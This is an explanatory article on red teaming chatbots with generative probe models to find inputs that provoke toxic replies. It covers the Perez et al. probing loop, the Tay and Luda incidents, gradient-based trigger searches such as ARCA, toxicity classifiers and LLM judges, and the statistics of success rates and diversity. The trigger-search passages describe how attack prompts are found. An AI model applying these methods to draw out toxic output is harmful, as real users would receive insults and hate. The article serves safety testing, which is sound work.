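# Using generative models to find inputs that make chatbots produce toxic replies, and building safety benchmarks from them

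## What generative probing is and why it is used

Generative probing tests a chatbot for toxic replies (replies that insult, threaten or express hatred) by having a second language model write the test inputs. The chatbot is called the target model, the second model is the probe generator, and each input is a probe. These probes are unrelated to linear probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Generative probing is a form of red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its faults. Much later work builds on the version described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

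Chatbots produce toxic text because they learned from text that contains it. The Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts* page reports that 2.1% of OpenWebText, a collection of news and blog articles that overlaps with the training data of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, is toxic. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally answered non-toxic inputs with non-toxic text, while toxic prompts were highly likely to draw toxic replies. In 2022, Perez and colleagues put half a million machine-written questions to Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Their classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive, though that rate is for a single, now outdated system. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, judged that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be very problematic for applications.

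Testing by hand easily misses rare failures. Suppose a chatbot replies toxically to one input in a thousand. A tester who tries 500 inputs from the same mix has a 0.999^500, or about 61%, chance of seeing no toxic reply, while a service that handles a million messages will produce about a thousand. Testers also cannot try every possible input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token messages. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the rest are still far more than any team of testers could write.

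### Tay and Luda

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after hostile users goaded it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote afterwards, in a passage that Perez and colleagues quote, that "we had made a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cites earlier research suggesting that users may be abusive in one in ten conversations with bots.

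Lee Luda, or Iruda, was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The startup Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, and more than 750,000 people used it. According to The Star's *South Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021), the company took it down in mid-January after accusations of bigotry towards sexual minorities, the #MeToo movement and disabled people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained the system on some 9.4 billion private messages from the KakaoTalk app, and Luda picked each reply from a store of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written. Most of the research concerns chatbots that generate their replies instead.

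Scatter Lab had fitted its chatbot Luda with a keyword filter. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reported that the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, had expected users to abuse the bot and conceded that no such filter could stop every inappropriate conversation. In *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*, Bu reported that Lee Jae-woong, founder of the internet company Daum, had demanded that the service be suspended until it passed minimum tests for discrimination and hate. Such tests need inputs, which people or software must produce.

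### The probing loop

Methods of generative probing differ mainly in how they produce the inputs. Around that step they share a loop, which Perez and colleagues write with two probability distributions and a scoring function:

1. The probe generator writes an input x, drawn from its distribution p_r(x).
2. The target model replies with some text y, drawn from p_t(y | x).
3. A toxicity classifier, usually itself a trained model, scores the reply with r(x, y), taking the input into account where it can.
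4. The tester keeps the probes whose replies score as toxic, or feeds them back so that the generator writes more like them.

The notation p(y | x) reflects what a language model is. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole reply of n tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

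Sampling a reply means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. The same input can therefore receive different replies from run to run, whereas greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives one fixed reply. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, treat this variation as a basic obstacle to explaining why a model produced a given text. It also means that a probe has a success rate under sampling. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, call this the induction success rate and define it as the share of several replies sampled for one context that their classifiers label unsafe. The context is whatever the target model has to reply to, whether one message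 or the dialogue so far.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which makes its outputs more like them. A tester can fine-tune the probe generator on probes that worked, so that it writes similar ones more often, and a developer can fine-tune the target model on better replies.

A tester's options also depend on their access to the target model. With black-box access, the tester can only send text to the model and read its replies. With white-box access, the tester can also use the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal number would change the result. Perez and colleagues designed their loop to need only black-box access to the target model and the classifier. A company that tests its own chatbot also has white-box access and can run as many tests as its computers allow, while outside users often face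 limits on how much they can send.

The loop lists only the replies that its classifier flags as toxic, so the classifier's errors affect the results. If the classifier flags harmless replies, people or other classifiers can check the list afterwards. Toxic replies that it misses never reach the list, which Perez and colleagues consider the worse error.

### What makes a vulnerability hidden

A vulnerability is hidden when ordinary testing would probably miss it. A chatbot that insults users who insult it has an easily found failure, because any tester who types a few rude sentences will see it. Vulnerabilities can be hidden in three ways, which can occur together.

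An input that looks harmless can still draw a toxic reply. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a common defence that these non-toxic-to-toxic cases get past, in which a classifier checks the user's message and, if it finds the message unsafe, the system returns a canned reply instead of the model's own. Zhang and colleagues consider low-toxicity inputs that draw unsafe replies more harmful than toxic ones because a classifier has little to detect in them. They are also harder to find, because toxic inputs generally had higher success rates in the chatbots that Zhang and colleagues tested.

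Other failures are infrequent. Only a few phrasings of a question may trigger them, or one phrasing may trigger them once in fifty samples. A tester who asks once and gets a civil answer has therefore learned little about how the chatbot would respond to other phrasings, or to the same one asked again.

Generative probing can also find failures that take several turns to appear, which no set of opening questions can reveal, however large. Perez and colleagues had their probe generator hold whole conversations with Dialogue-Prompted Gopher and found that offensive replies tended to become more likely as the conversation went on, under every adversarial method they tried.

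### Other sources of test inputs

Before probe generators, researchers obtained test inputs in other ways, which they still use. The simplest is to write the inputs by hand, often as templates, which are sentences with a gap where a program inserts the names of different groups of people. The tester knows exactly what each input tests, but a template covers only the failure its author had in mind. Perez and colleagues point out that a handwritten list of groups will probably leave many out, especially groups with few members among the developers.

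Taking prompts from web text avoids relying on anyone's imagination. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) uses 100,000 sentence snippets of varying toxicity from the web. Each comes from a sentence cut in two. The model under test continues the opening, and a scoring service called Perspective API rates the continuation. Some seemingly innocuous openings reliably led models to produce toxic text, and most of the models could produce something toxic within a hundred samples. The models tested were GPT-2 and its contemporaries, which are long out of date.

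Web text contains only what people happened to write, so a tester who wants to know how a chatbot handles one unusual kind of question may find hardly any examples. A probe generator can produce thousands from a short instruction. Half a sentence from the web is also a poor substitute for a message to a chatbot.

Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research paid crowdworkers to hold conversations with several chatbots of the time, including the company's BlenderBot, and to goad them into unsafe replies while keeping the talk natural. Conversations ran to 14 turns. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and estimated how many people would object to it. Three other annotators later verified the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset contains 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and the bots produced a third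 of those.

The other two thirds came from the workers, who often found it easiest to provoke a bot by being offensive themselves or by asking improper questions. More than 42% of the dialogues contain at least three such messages. BAD therefore covers harmless-looking inputs rather thinly. Perez and colleagues classed 36% of the questions in BAD as offensive, compared with 2.3% of the machine-written questions from their simplest generation method. Of the 100 noun phrases that most strongly marked a reply from their chatbot as offensive, 37 did not occur anywhere in BAD. The chatbots differed, so some of that gap may come from the models and not from the testers. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automatic testing find different faults and should be used together.

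Token-level optimisation adjusts a string of tokens until the target model fails, instead of writing an input. Eric Wallace and colleagues used it in 2019 to find universal triggers, short token sequences after which GPT-2 tended to produce toxic text. The search starts from arbitrary tokens. For each position, it uses the gradient to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would raise the chance of a toxic output. It then computes the exact increase for the few most promising tokens, inserts the best one and moves to the next position.

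Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, developed this into an algorithm called ARCA, which searches for a prompt x and an output o at the same time. The tester writes an objective φ(x, o) that is high for the behaviour in question, for instance a non-toxic prompt that names a celebrity together with a toxic output. ARCA then tries to maximise

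φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where the second term rewards outputs that the model would really give to that prompt and λ sets its weight. The algorithm changes one token at a time, in the prompt or in the output, and stops when the model's greedy completion of x is exactly o and the objective is high enough, or when it runs out of steps. Earlier searches relied on a single gradient to rank candidate tokens. For a token in the output, that gradient reflects how the token affects what comes after it and ignores how likely the model was to produce the token in the first place; for the last token it is zero. ARCA computes the missing part exactly and estimates the rest by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens. On the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 it found hundreds of prompts that led to toxic statements about celebrities, and prompts found on GPT-2 often produced similar failures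 on GPT-3.

Such a search can find failures too rare for sampling to turn up, and Jones and colleagues argue that it needs far less computation than fine-tuning a probe generator. But it needs gradients, so it cannot run directly on a chatbot that a tester can reach only through a website. Perez and colleagues describe the results of earlier searches as arbitrary or unintelligible, and although Jones and colleagues add terms that favour probable text, many of the prompts they print are ungrammatical fragments. An attacker will use nonsense if it works, but ordinary users won't type it by accident, and developers learn little from it about which topics or kinds of question cause trouble. A probe generator starts from a model of ordinary language, so its probes are usually sentences that a person might write.

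### Benchmark or training material

A tester can turn a stock of working probes into a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs that anyone can use to measure and compare target models. The tester can also use the probes for detoxification, which means changing a model or its surroundings so that it produces fewer toxic replies. Xu and colleagues planned for both uses from the start. They used 5,080 of the BAD dialogues for training and 513 for validation, and held back 191 as a test set. Scatter Lab also said it would use the hostile messages Luda had received as training material.

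The same probe cannot be used both to train a model and to benchmark it. A model trained on a set of probes can learn the right answers to those particular sentences and remain just as weak on similar ones, so a good score on the set would not show how it handles the others. A benchmark must also stay fixed so that scores from different years are comparable, whereas a developer needs new probes once training has stopped the model from failing on the old ones. The two purposes also favour different probes. A benchmark needs inputs that provoke toxic replies from many models, while a developer repairing one chatbot needs the inputs that make that chatbot fail, including those that affect no other model.

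Publishing test data makes it harder to keep separate from training data. In 2025, *Optimus*, a study of how to defend chatbots against toxic training data, deliberately used toxic samples from BAD, which Xu and colleagues had collected five years earlier, for fine-tuning. A developer who gathers public dialogue data in bulk could train on the 191 test dialogues without noticing, and the resulting score would look like an improvement in safety.

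## Measuring toxicity, success rate and diversity

Studies that use generative models to probe chatbots usually report what share of the chatbot's replies were toxic, how often each probe drew a toxic reply, and how much the probes differed from one another. The first two figures depend on the toxicity classifier.

### Scoring the reply alone or in context

Perspective API, the scoring service used in RealToxicityPrompts, gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017, originally for moderating comments on websites. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The service also scores attributes such as insult, threat and profanity separately. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic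 had used the tool to help evaluate their models' output.

Researchers turn the score into a yes-or-no label with a threshold, usually 0.5. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports 88% agreement between labels at this threshold and human raters, citing Gehman and colleagues. It also describes the score as calibrated, so that a text scored 0.5 has a 50% chance of being toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) objects that the scores match no real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Most chatbots give toxic replies far less than half the time. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity when half the texts are toxic, it means only about a 16% chance when 2% are.

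Perspective scores each text without the conversation around it, so it can miss toxicity that depends on context. In a mild example from Zhang and colleagues, a user suggested poking people with sticks for fun, and BlenderBot replied that it agreed and liked the excitement. Those words are harmless on their own, but here they endorse hurting people. The user's message scored only 0.28 for toxicity but had an induction success rate of 0.9 with BlenderBot, while an insulting message that scored 0.71 had a rate of 0.1. Context can also make a reply acceptable, such as when a chatbot repeats an insult to object to it. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which classifiers labelled such counterspeech as hateful.

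A context-aware classifier judges a reply together with the dialogue before it. Xu and colleagues trained one, the BAD classifier, which has about 600 million parameters and labels replies as safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues combined it with Perspective, counting a reply as safe only if the BAD classifier labelled it safe and none of eight Perspective scores exceeded 0.5. One of those scores measures flirtation, so some replies they counted as unsafe may not have been insulting.

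Perez and colleagues found that Perspective and other classifiers without access to the dialogue history were inaccurate on their chatbot's replies. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on BAD instead. Comparing it with the BAD classifier requires a few standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. F1 combines them:

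F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Gopher classifier and the BAD classifier were about equally accurate on BAD (84.5% and 85.1%). Perez and colleagues chose their own Gopher classifier because it had a higher F1 (87.5% compared with 80.8%), but the two F1 scores probably do not measure the same thing. At 84.5% accuracy, an F1 of 87.5% is possible only if at least 54% of the test items belong to the class that the F1 describes. Only about 40% of the utterances in BAD are offensive, so the Gopher classifier's F1 may measure how well it recognises safe utterances.

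A classifier that uses context can also learn misleading patterns from it. In BAD, the human worker always spoke first and so wrote all the odd-numbered turns, which were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the others. The Gopher classifier learned this pattern and flagged too many of the probe generator's opening questions. When Perez and colleagues added a "Hello" turn before each question, making the question an even-numbered turn, the share of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

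### Classifiers on real chatbot messages

Many toxicity classifiers were trained on social media, where people mostly post their views, but chatbot users more often ask questions or give instructions. To test how much this matters, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected messages that real users had typed to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in the spring of 2023. Four researchers used Perspective to set aside messages that were very unlikely to be toxic, then labelled the rest. The paper reports 10,166 examples (10,165 in UC San Diego's *Working Towards Toxic-Free AI*). About 7.1% are toxic, including a small group of jailbreaks (messages meant to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules).

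Lin and colleagues tested two commercial services and two published classifiers, HateBERT and ToxDectRoberta. They also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on half of the ToxicChat data. The scores below are percentages, measured on the human-labelled part of the other half.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (threshold 0.7) | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
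| OpenAI moderation | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Perspective was usually right when it flagged a message, but it missed more than 97% of the toxic ones. HateBERT caught most of them but raised about fifteen false alarms for every correct flag. Training on suitable data made a large difference. Lin and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa model on each of six older datasets. ConvAbuse, which also comes from conversations with chatbots, gave the best result of the six, an F1 of 51.6%.

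These results are for 2023 systems, and the labels describe what users wrote, so they do not show how well the classifiers would detect toxic replies. They are still relevant to non-toxic-to-toxic cases, because a tester has to classify the probe as well as the reply. A classifier with low recall will label many toxic probes non-toxic, so the tester will count too many of these cases. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), an early study of such cases that relied on tools like Perspective, acknowledges that it is hard to set a proper threshold because the definition of toxicity is so subjective.

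### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. After the closure, nobody will be able to check those scores or produce comparable ones for a new model.

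Comparisons over time were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the classifier in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. A new chatbot could therefore appear safer than an old one because Jigsaw had updated the classifier between the two tests. For this reason, Saglam and Kalogerias reran every method they compared.

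Hartmann and colleagues also object that a whole field adopted one company's definition of toxicity, Jigsaw's. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which fits poorly with the idea that toxicity drives people away. Jigsaw's published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but its annotators could label a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

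The classifier's mistakes can also go unnoticed, because developers have used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues report that it flags African-American English too often, and that an early version gave high scores to harmless sentences in which someone said he was gay. Filtering with it removes such text from the training data, and a model that then avoids such text gets a good score from the same tool. The errors also vary by language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

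Some of this criticism reflects how much Jigsaw published about its tool. Hartmann and colleagues concede that nobody has comparable evidence about Perspective's closed competitors, which may be no better. To preserve a basis for comparison, they have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can check a new classifier against those scores, but the archive doesn't include scores for new chatbot replies.

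The proposed replacements have weaknesses of their own:

- Detoxify, the most used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind its "latest" label, which recreates the old problem of unversioned updates.
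- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models from Meta and Google that the companies trained to detect unsafe text. Anyone can download and keep a copy, and the user supplies the definition of unsafe text as written instructions. Two studies with different instructions will therefore measure different things, even if they use the same model.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights reported alongside them. They want any replacement to have a fixed, citable version and to take account of who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. They wrote a position paper and did not test the replacements.

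### Language models as judges

General-purpose language models can also classify replies. The tester gives the model the context, the reply and a definition of unsafe text, and asks for a label. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommended such models to users of its Perspective plugin. According to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 has reached F1 scores above 75% on standard toxicity benchmarks without labelled examples, which is at least as good as non-expert human annotators. Sarcasm and coded hate speech remain difficult to classify.

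Most recent studies that compare such judges with people concern unsafe replies of many kinds, such as dangerous instructions, so their results may not hold for insults. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared human labels with those of a language-model judge on the same 500 replies. The labels matched on 454 replies (271 safe and 183 unsafe), or 90.8%. Given how often each side used each label, 51.2% would have matched by chance, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.81.

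Other studies found both higher and lower values. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.86 between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator on 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. In *IndicSafe* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o reached only 0.64 on 3,000 replies, mostly in South Asian languages. The task was harder because the judge chose among four labels, including "ambiguous". *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) took a majority vote of three judges and found about 94% agreement with people. Its sample contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from each language, so the figure may not hold where harmful replies are rare.

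Human annotators also disagree with one another, which limits how closely a judge can match them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). *Chain of Risk* (2026), which used 80 examples, found that judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

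A judge with similar agreement can still err mostly in one direction. Of the 46 disagreements in *SARSteer*, 43 were safe replies that the judge labelled unsafe, often because they touched on a dangerous subject. *SARSteer* concludes that its measured rates of unsafe replies are upper bounds. That is reasonable for this judge, but other models may err the other way. Help Net Security reports that models trained mainly to follow instructions tend to miss abuse, whereas models trained on human ratings to be cautious tend to flag too much.

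A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is asked to detect. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognised explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice on regulated subjects such as finance. That is fairly good news for toxicity testing, since many insults and threats are explicit. The judge's instructions also affect the count. *When Safety Speaks a Language*, for example, told its judges to treat incoherent replies as safe, so a model that produced gibberish would look harmless. For these reasons, Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the settings and instructions of any language model they use as a judge.

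### Estimating how often a probe works

The induction success rate of a context is the number of replies labelled unsafe divided by the number sampled. Zhang and colleagues sampled only ten replies for each context to keep the cost down, so their estimates are rough. If the true rate is p and the tester samples n independent replies, the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically lies from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 0.5 and ten replies, it is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. About a third of the time, a context with that true rate will score 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher. Anyone who keeps only the contexts that score above some threshold will therefore keep some whose true rate is below it.

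Halving the error takes four times as many replies, and 100 replies reduce it to 0.05. Ten safe replies in a row are weak evidence that a probe is harmless, since a probe that draws toxic replies a quarter of the time will produce such a run about 6% of the time.

The success rate also depends on how the target model's tokens are sampled. Zhang and colleagues sampled each token from the ten most probable, while Perez and colleagues sampled from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities added up to 80%. Settings that exclude improbable tokens can also exclude some rare toxic replies, so two studies could report different rates for the same model and the same probe.

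The 3.7% rate that Perez and colleagues reported for Dialogue-Prompted Gopher comes from one reply to each question. One reply is little evidence about any single question, but with half a million questions the standard error of the overall rate is only about 0.03 percentage points. Other studies sample several replies to each prompt and take the highest toxicity score, as Saglam and Kalogerias did with three replies per prompt. This maximum tends to rise with the number of replies, so it is comparable only between studies that sampled the same number per prompt.

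### False positives when toxic replies are rare

Sampling more replies does nothing about the classifier's own errors. Take an invented classifier that flags 3.7% of all replies. It has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 2%, which means that it flags 2% of the harmless replies. If t is the true share of toxic replies, then

0.037 = 0.80t + 0.02(1 − t)

t = (0.037 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 0.022

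The true rate of toxic replies is about 2.2%. Among half a million replies, about 10,900 would be toxic, of which the classifier would catch 8,700 and miss 2,200. It would also flag about 9,800 harmless replies, so fewer than half of the flagged replies would be toxic. The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The true rate would be 3.4% if the false-positive rate were 1%, and 0.9% if it were 3%.

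The same problem affects judges that agree well with people. The judge in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe replies (13.7%) and caught 183 of 186 unsafe ones. If a chatbot replied unsafely 2% of the time, a judge with those error rates would flag about 15% of its replies, and only about one flag in eight would be correct. The share of correct flags would probably be higher in practice, because ordinary conversation contains fewer of the dangerous subjects that caused this judge's false flags.

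Zhang and colleagues checked their classifiers by hand on 100 pairs of contexts and replies. The classifiers correctly labelled the reply as safe or unsafe in 86% of the pairs, and the category of the context in 91%. With only 100 pairs, the 86% figure could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low. The pairs also came from BAD+, a set of probes that Zhang and colleagues had selected for their high success rates, and the classifiers labelled about 80% of the replies to those probes unsafe. If the true share is similar, labelling every reply unsafe would have been correct about 80% of the time. The check is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifiers flag harmless replies in ordinary conversation.

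A better check is to have people label random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged replies. Labelling flagged replies gives the precision and takes fairly little work. Recall is harder to measure because missed toxic replies are rare. With the invented classifier above, 1,000 unflagged replies would contain only four or five toxic ones. Testers can lower the threshold to miss fewer, as Perez and colleagues suggest, but they will then have more false positives to sort out. False positives matter more when testers train a probe generator on the classifier's scores, because the generator can learn to write probes that produce them.

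### Measuring diversity

A high success rate can come from a thousand near-copies of one question, so testers also measure how much their probes differ. Consider an invented set of three:

- A: "what do you think of my neighbour"
- B: "what do you think of my boss"
- C: "tell me about the people next door"

A shares most of its words with B, which is a question about different people, and none with C, which is a request for almost the same thing as A.

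Self-BLEU measures how much wording a set of probes shares, so lower values mean more diversity. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares two texts by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The usual version finds the share of one text's n-grams that also appear in the other, for runs of one to four words, and takes the fourth root of the product of the four shares. It also applies a penalty if the text is shorter than the one it is compared with. For A against B, the shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. Their product is 3/7, and its fourth root is about 0.81. C has nothing in common with A or B, so it scores 0. Self-BLEU is the average of each probe's highest score, which here is (0.81 + 0.81 + 0) / 3, or 0.54.

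Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the set divided by the total number of n-grams, so higher values mean more diversity. Each of the three probes contains four runs of four words, twelve in total. A and B share three of them, so there are nine different runs and Distinct-4 is 9/12, or 0.75.

Embedding distance measures differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and places texts with similar meanings close together. A common measure is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but if a model gave A the vector (1, 0), B (0.6, 0.8) and C (0.96, 0.28), the distance would be 0.40 between A and B but only 0.04 between A and C. This method therefore identifies A and C as the near-duplicates.

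Each metric has limitations. Self-BLEU and Distinct-n count paraphrases as different probes, and a set of random words would score very well on both. Distinct-n also tends to fall as a set grows, because common phrases recur, so Zhang and colleagues compared sets of equal size. Embedding distance depends on the embedding model, which may place two questions close together even if they name different groups of people, and that difference can determine whether a chatbot replies toxically.

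Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Perez and colleagues measured a Self-BLEU of 48.5 out of 100 for questions from BAD, while Zhang and colleagues reported 0.25 out of 1 for messages from the same dataset. Both compared each text with 1,000 others, but Perez and colleagues used only questions that open a conversation, whereas Zhang and colleagues used all kinds of messages that often drew unsafe replies.

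Using several metrics helps only if they measure different things. Perez and colleagues also calculated the share of unique three-word sequences and two statistics based on word and phrase frequencies. For their largest probe generator, these metrics all ranked the generation methods in the same order as Self-BLEU, but they all count words rather than measure meaning.

All these metrics also leave out the target model's replies. Probes that vary widely in subject and style can all expose the same fault, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user proposes.

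## Finding out which inputs already provoke toxic replies

Before generating any probes, a tester can feed existing text to the target model and record which inputs draw toxic replies. This gives a baseline that generated probes should beat, since a probe generator is of little use if random forum comments draw toxic replies just as often. It also yields examples of inputs that work. *Why So Toxic?* describes a large 2022 baseline study of this kind. Its researchers later trained a probe generator, ToxicBuddy, on the inputs that had worked.

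### Sorting pairs by the toxicity of input and reply

The researchers took a million comments from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, which is known for its toxicity, and another million from four Reddit forums (funny, movies, politics and worldnews). They kept only comments of 5 to 20 words and sent each one, without earlier conversation, to two chatbots that are now long out of date. BlenderBot-small had about 90 million parameters, and its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations meant to teach skills such as listening. TwitterBot had more than 700 million parameters and was trained on Twitter conversations.

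Both chatbots used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial replies at the same time and returns the best one it finds. Like greedy decoding, it gives one fixed reply to each input, so the study does not measure success rates under sampling.

The researchers labelled every comment and reply with Perspective API, using the usual threshold of 0.5. Each pair then belonged to one of four groups. For /pol/ comments sent to BlenderBot-small, the groups were:

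- toxic comment, toxic reply: 3.17%
- toxic comment, non-toxic reply: 24.98%
- non-toxic comment, toxic reply: 5.21%
- non-toxic comment, non-toxic reply: 66.64%

These figures are shares of all the pairs. Altogether 8.38% of the replies were toxic, and about 62% of those (5.21 / 8.38) followed non-toxic comments. That does not mean non-toxic comments were more provocative, because they made up 72% of the input. To find the rate at which each kind of comment drew toxic replies, one has to divide by the number of comments of that kind:

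toxic comments: 3.17 / (3.17 + 24.98) ≈ 11.3%

non-toxic comments: 5.21 / (5.21 + 66.64) ≈ 7.3%

A toxic comment was therefore about one and a half times as likely as a non-toxic one to draw a toxic reply. The paper compares shares rather than rates, so it presents this combination as an exception to the rule that toxic comments are more likely to provoke toxic replies. Once the shares are converted to rates, the rule holds for both chatbots on all five sets of comments.

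The paper's introduction instead describes the 5.21% as a share of the toxic replies, but the table must be right because its four figures add up to 100%. If the introduction were right, about 95% of the toxic replies would have followed toxic comments, and a filter on users' messages would have prevented nearly all of them.

The table below gives the rates for /pol/ and for the Reddit forums with the highest and lowest rates, calculated from the published shares.

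| Comments | Chatbot | Toxic replies to toxic comments | Toxic replies to non-toxic comments | Share of toxic replies that followed non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan /pol/ | BlenderBot-small | 11.3% | 7.3% | 62% |
| 4chan /pol/ | TwitterBot | 15.3% | 3.7% | 38% |
| Reddit politics | BlenderBot-small | 6.5% | 1.2% | 48% |
| Reddit politics | TwitterBot | 13.1% | 1.7% | 41% |
| Reddit movies | BlenderBot-small | 4.0% | 0.5% | 47% |
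| Reddit movies | TwitterBot | 8.1% | 1.0% | 45% |

On Reddit, toxic comments were roughly six to eight times as likely as non-toxic ones to draw a toxic reply. On /pol/, BlenderBot-small replied toxically to 7.3% of non-toxic comments, which is unusually high. Perspective may have mislabelled some of the board's coded hostility as non-toxic. Three of the researchers labelled 950 comments, probes and replies by hand and found that Perspective had detected only 64% of the toxic ones. But TwitterBot received the same comments and replied toxically to only 3.7% of the non-toxic ones, so mislabelling can't be the whole explanation.

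The kind of text affects how often a chatbot gives a toxic reply, as does the text's toxicity. The researchers also sent the half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts to three other chatbots. Toxic half-sentences drew toxic replies between 1.1% (DialoGPT) and 5.3% (the largest BlenderBot) of the time, and non-toxic ones did so at most 0.23% of the time. A tester who used only RealToxicityPrompts would have concluded that harmless-looking input almost never provokes toxic replies.

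### What the harmless-looking inputs had in common

The researchers then looked for patterns in the non-toxic /pol/ comments that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot-small. The most frequent words and word pairs mostly concerned race, gender and politics. Many of the most frequent three-word sequences came from questions, and counts of each comment's last token, usually a punctuation mark, also suggested that questions were common. Some of the questions were generic, such as asking what somebody meant by something. The researchers suggest that a rare name in such a question may have led the chatbot to produce nearly random words, some of them toxic.

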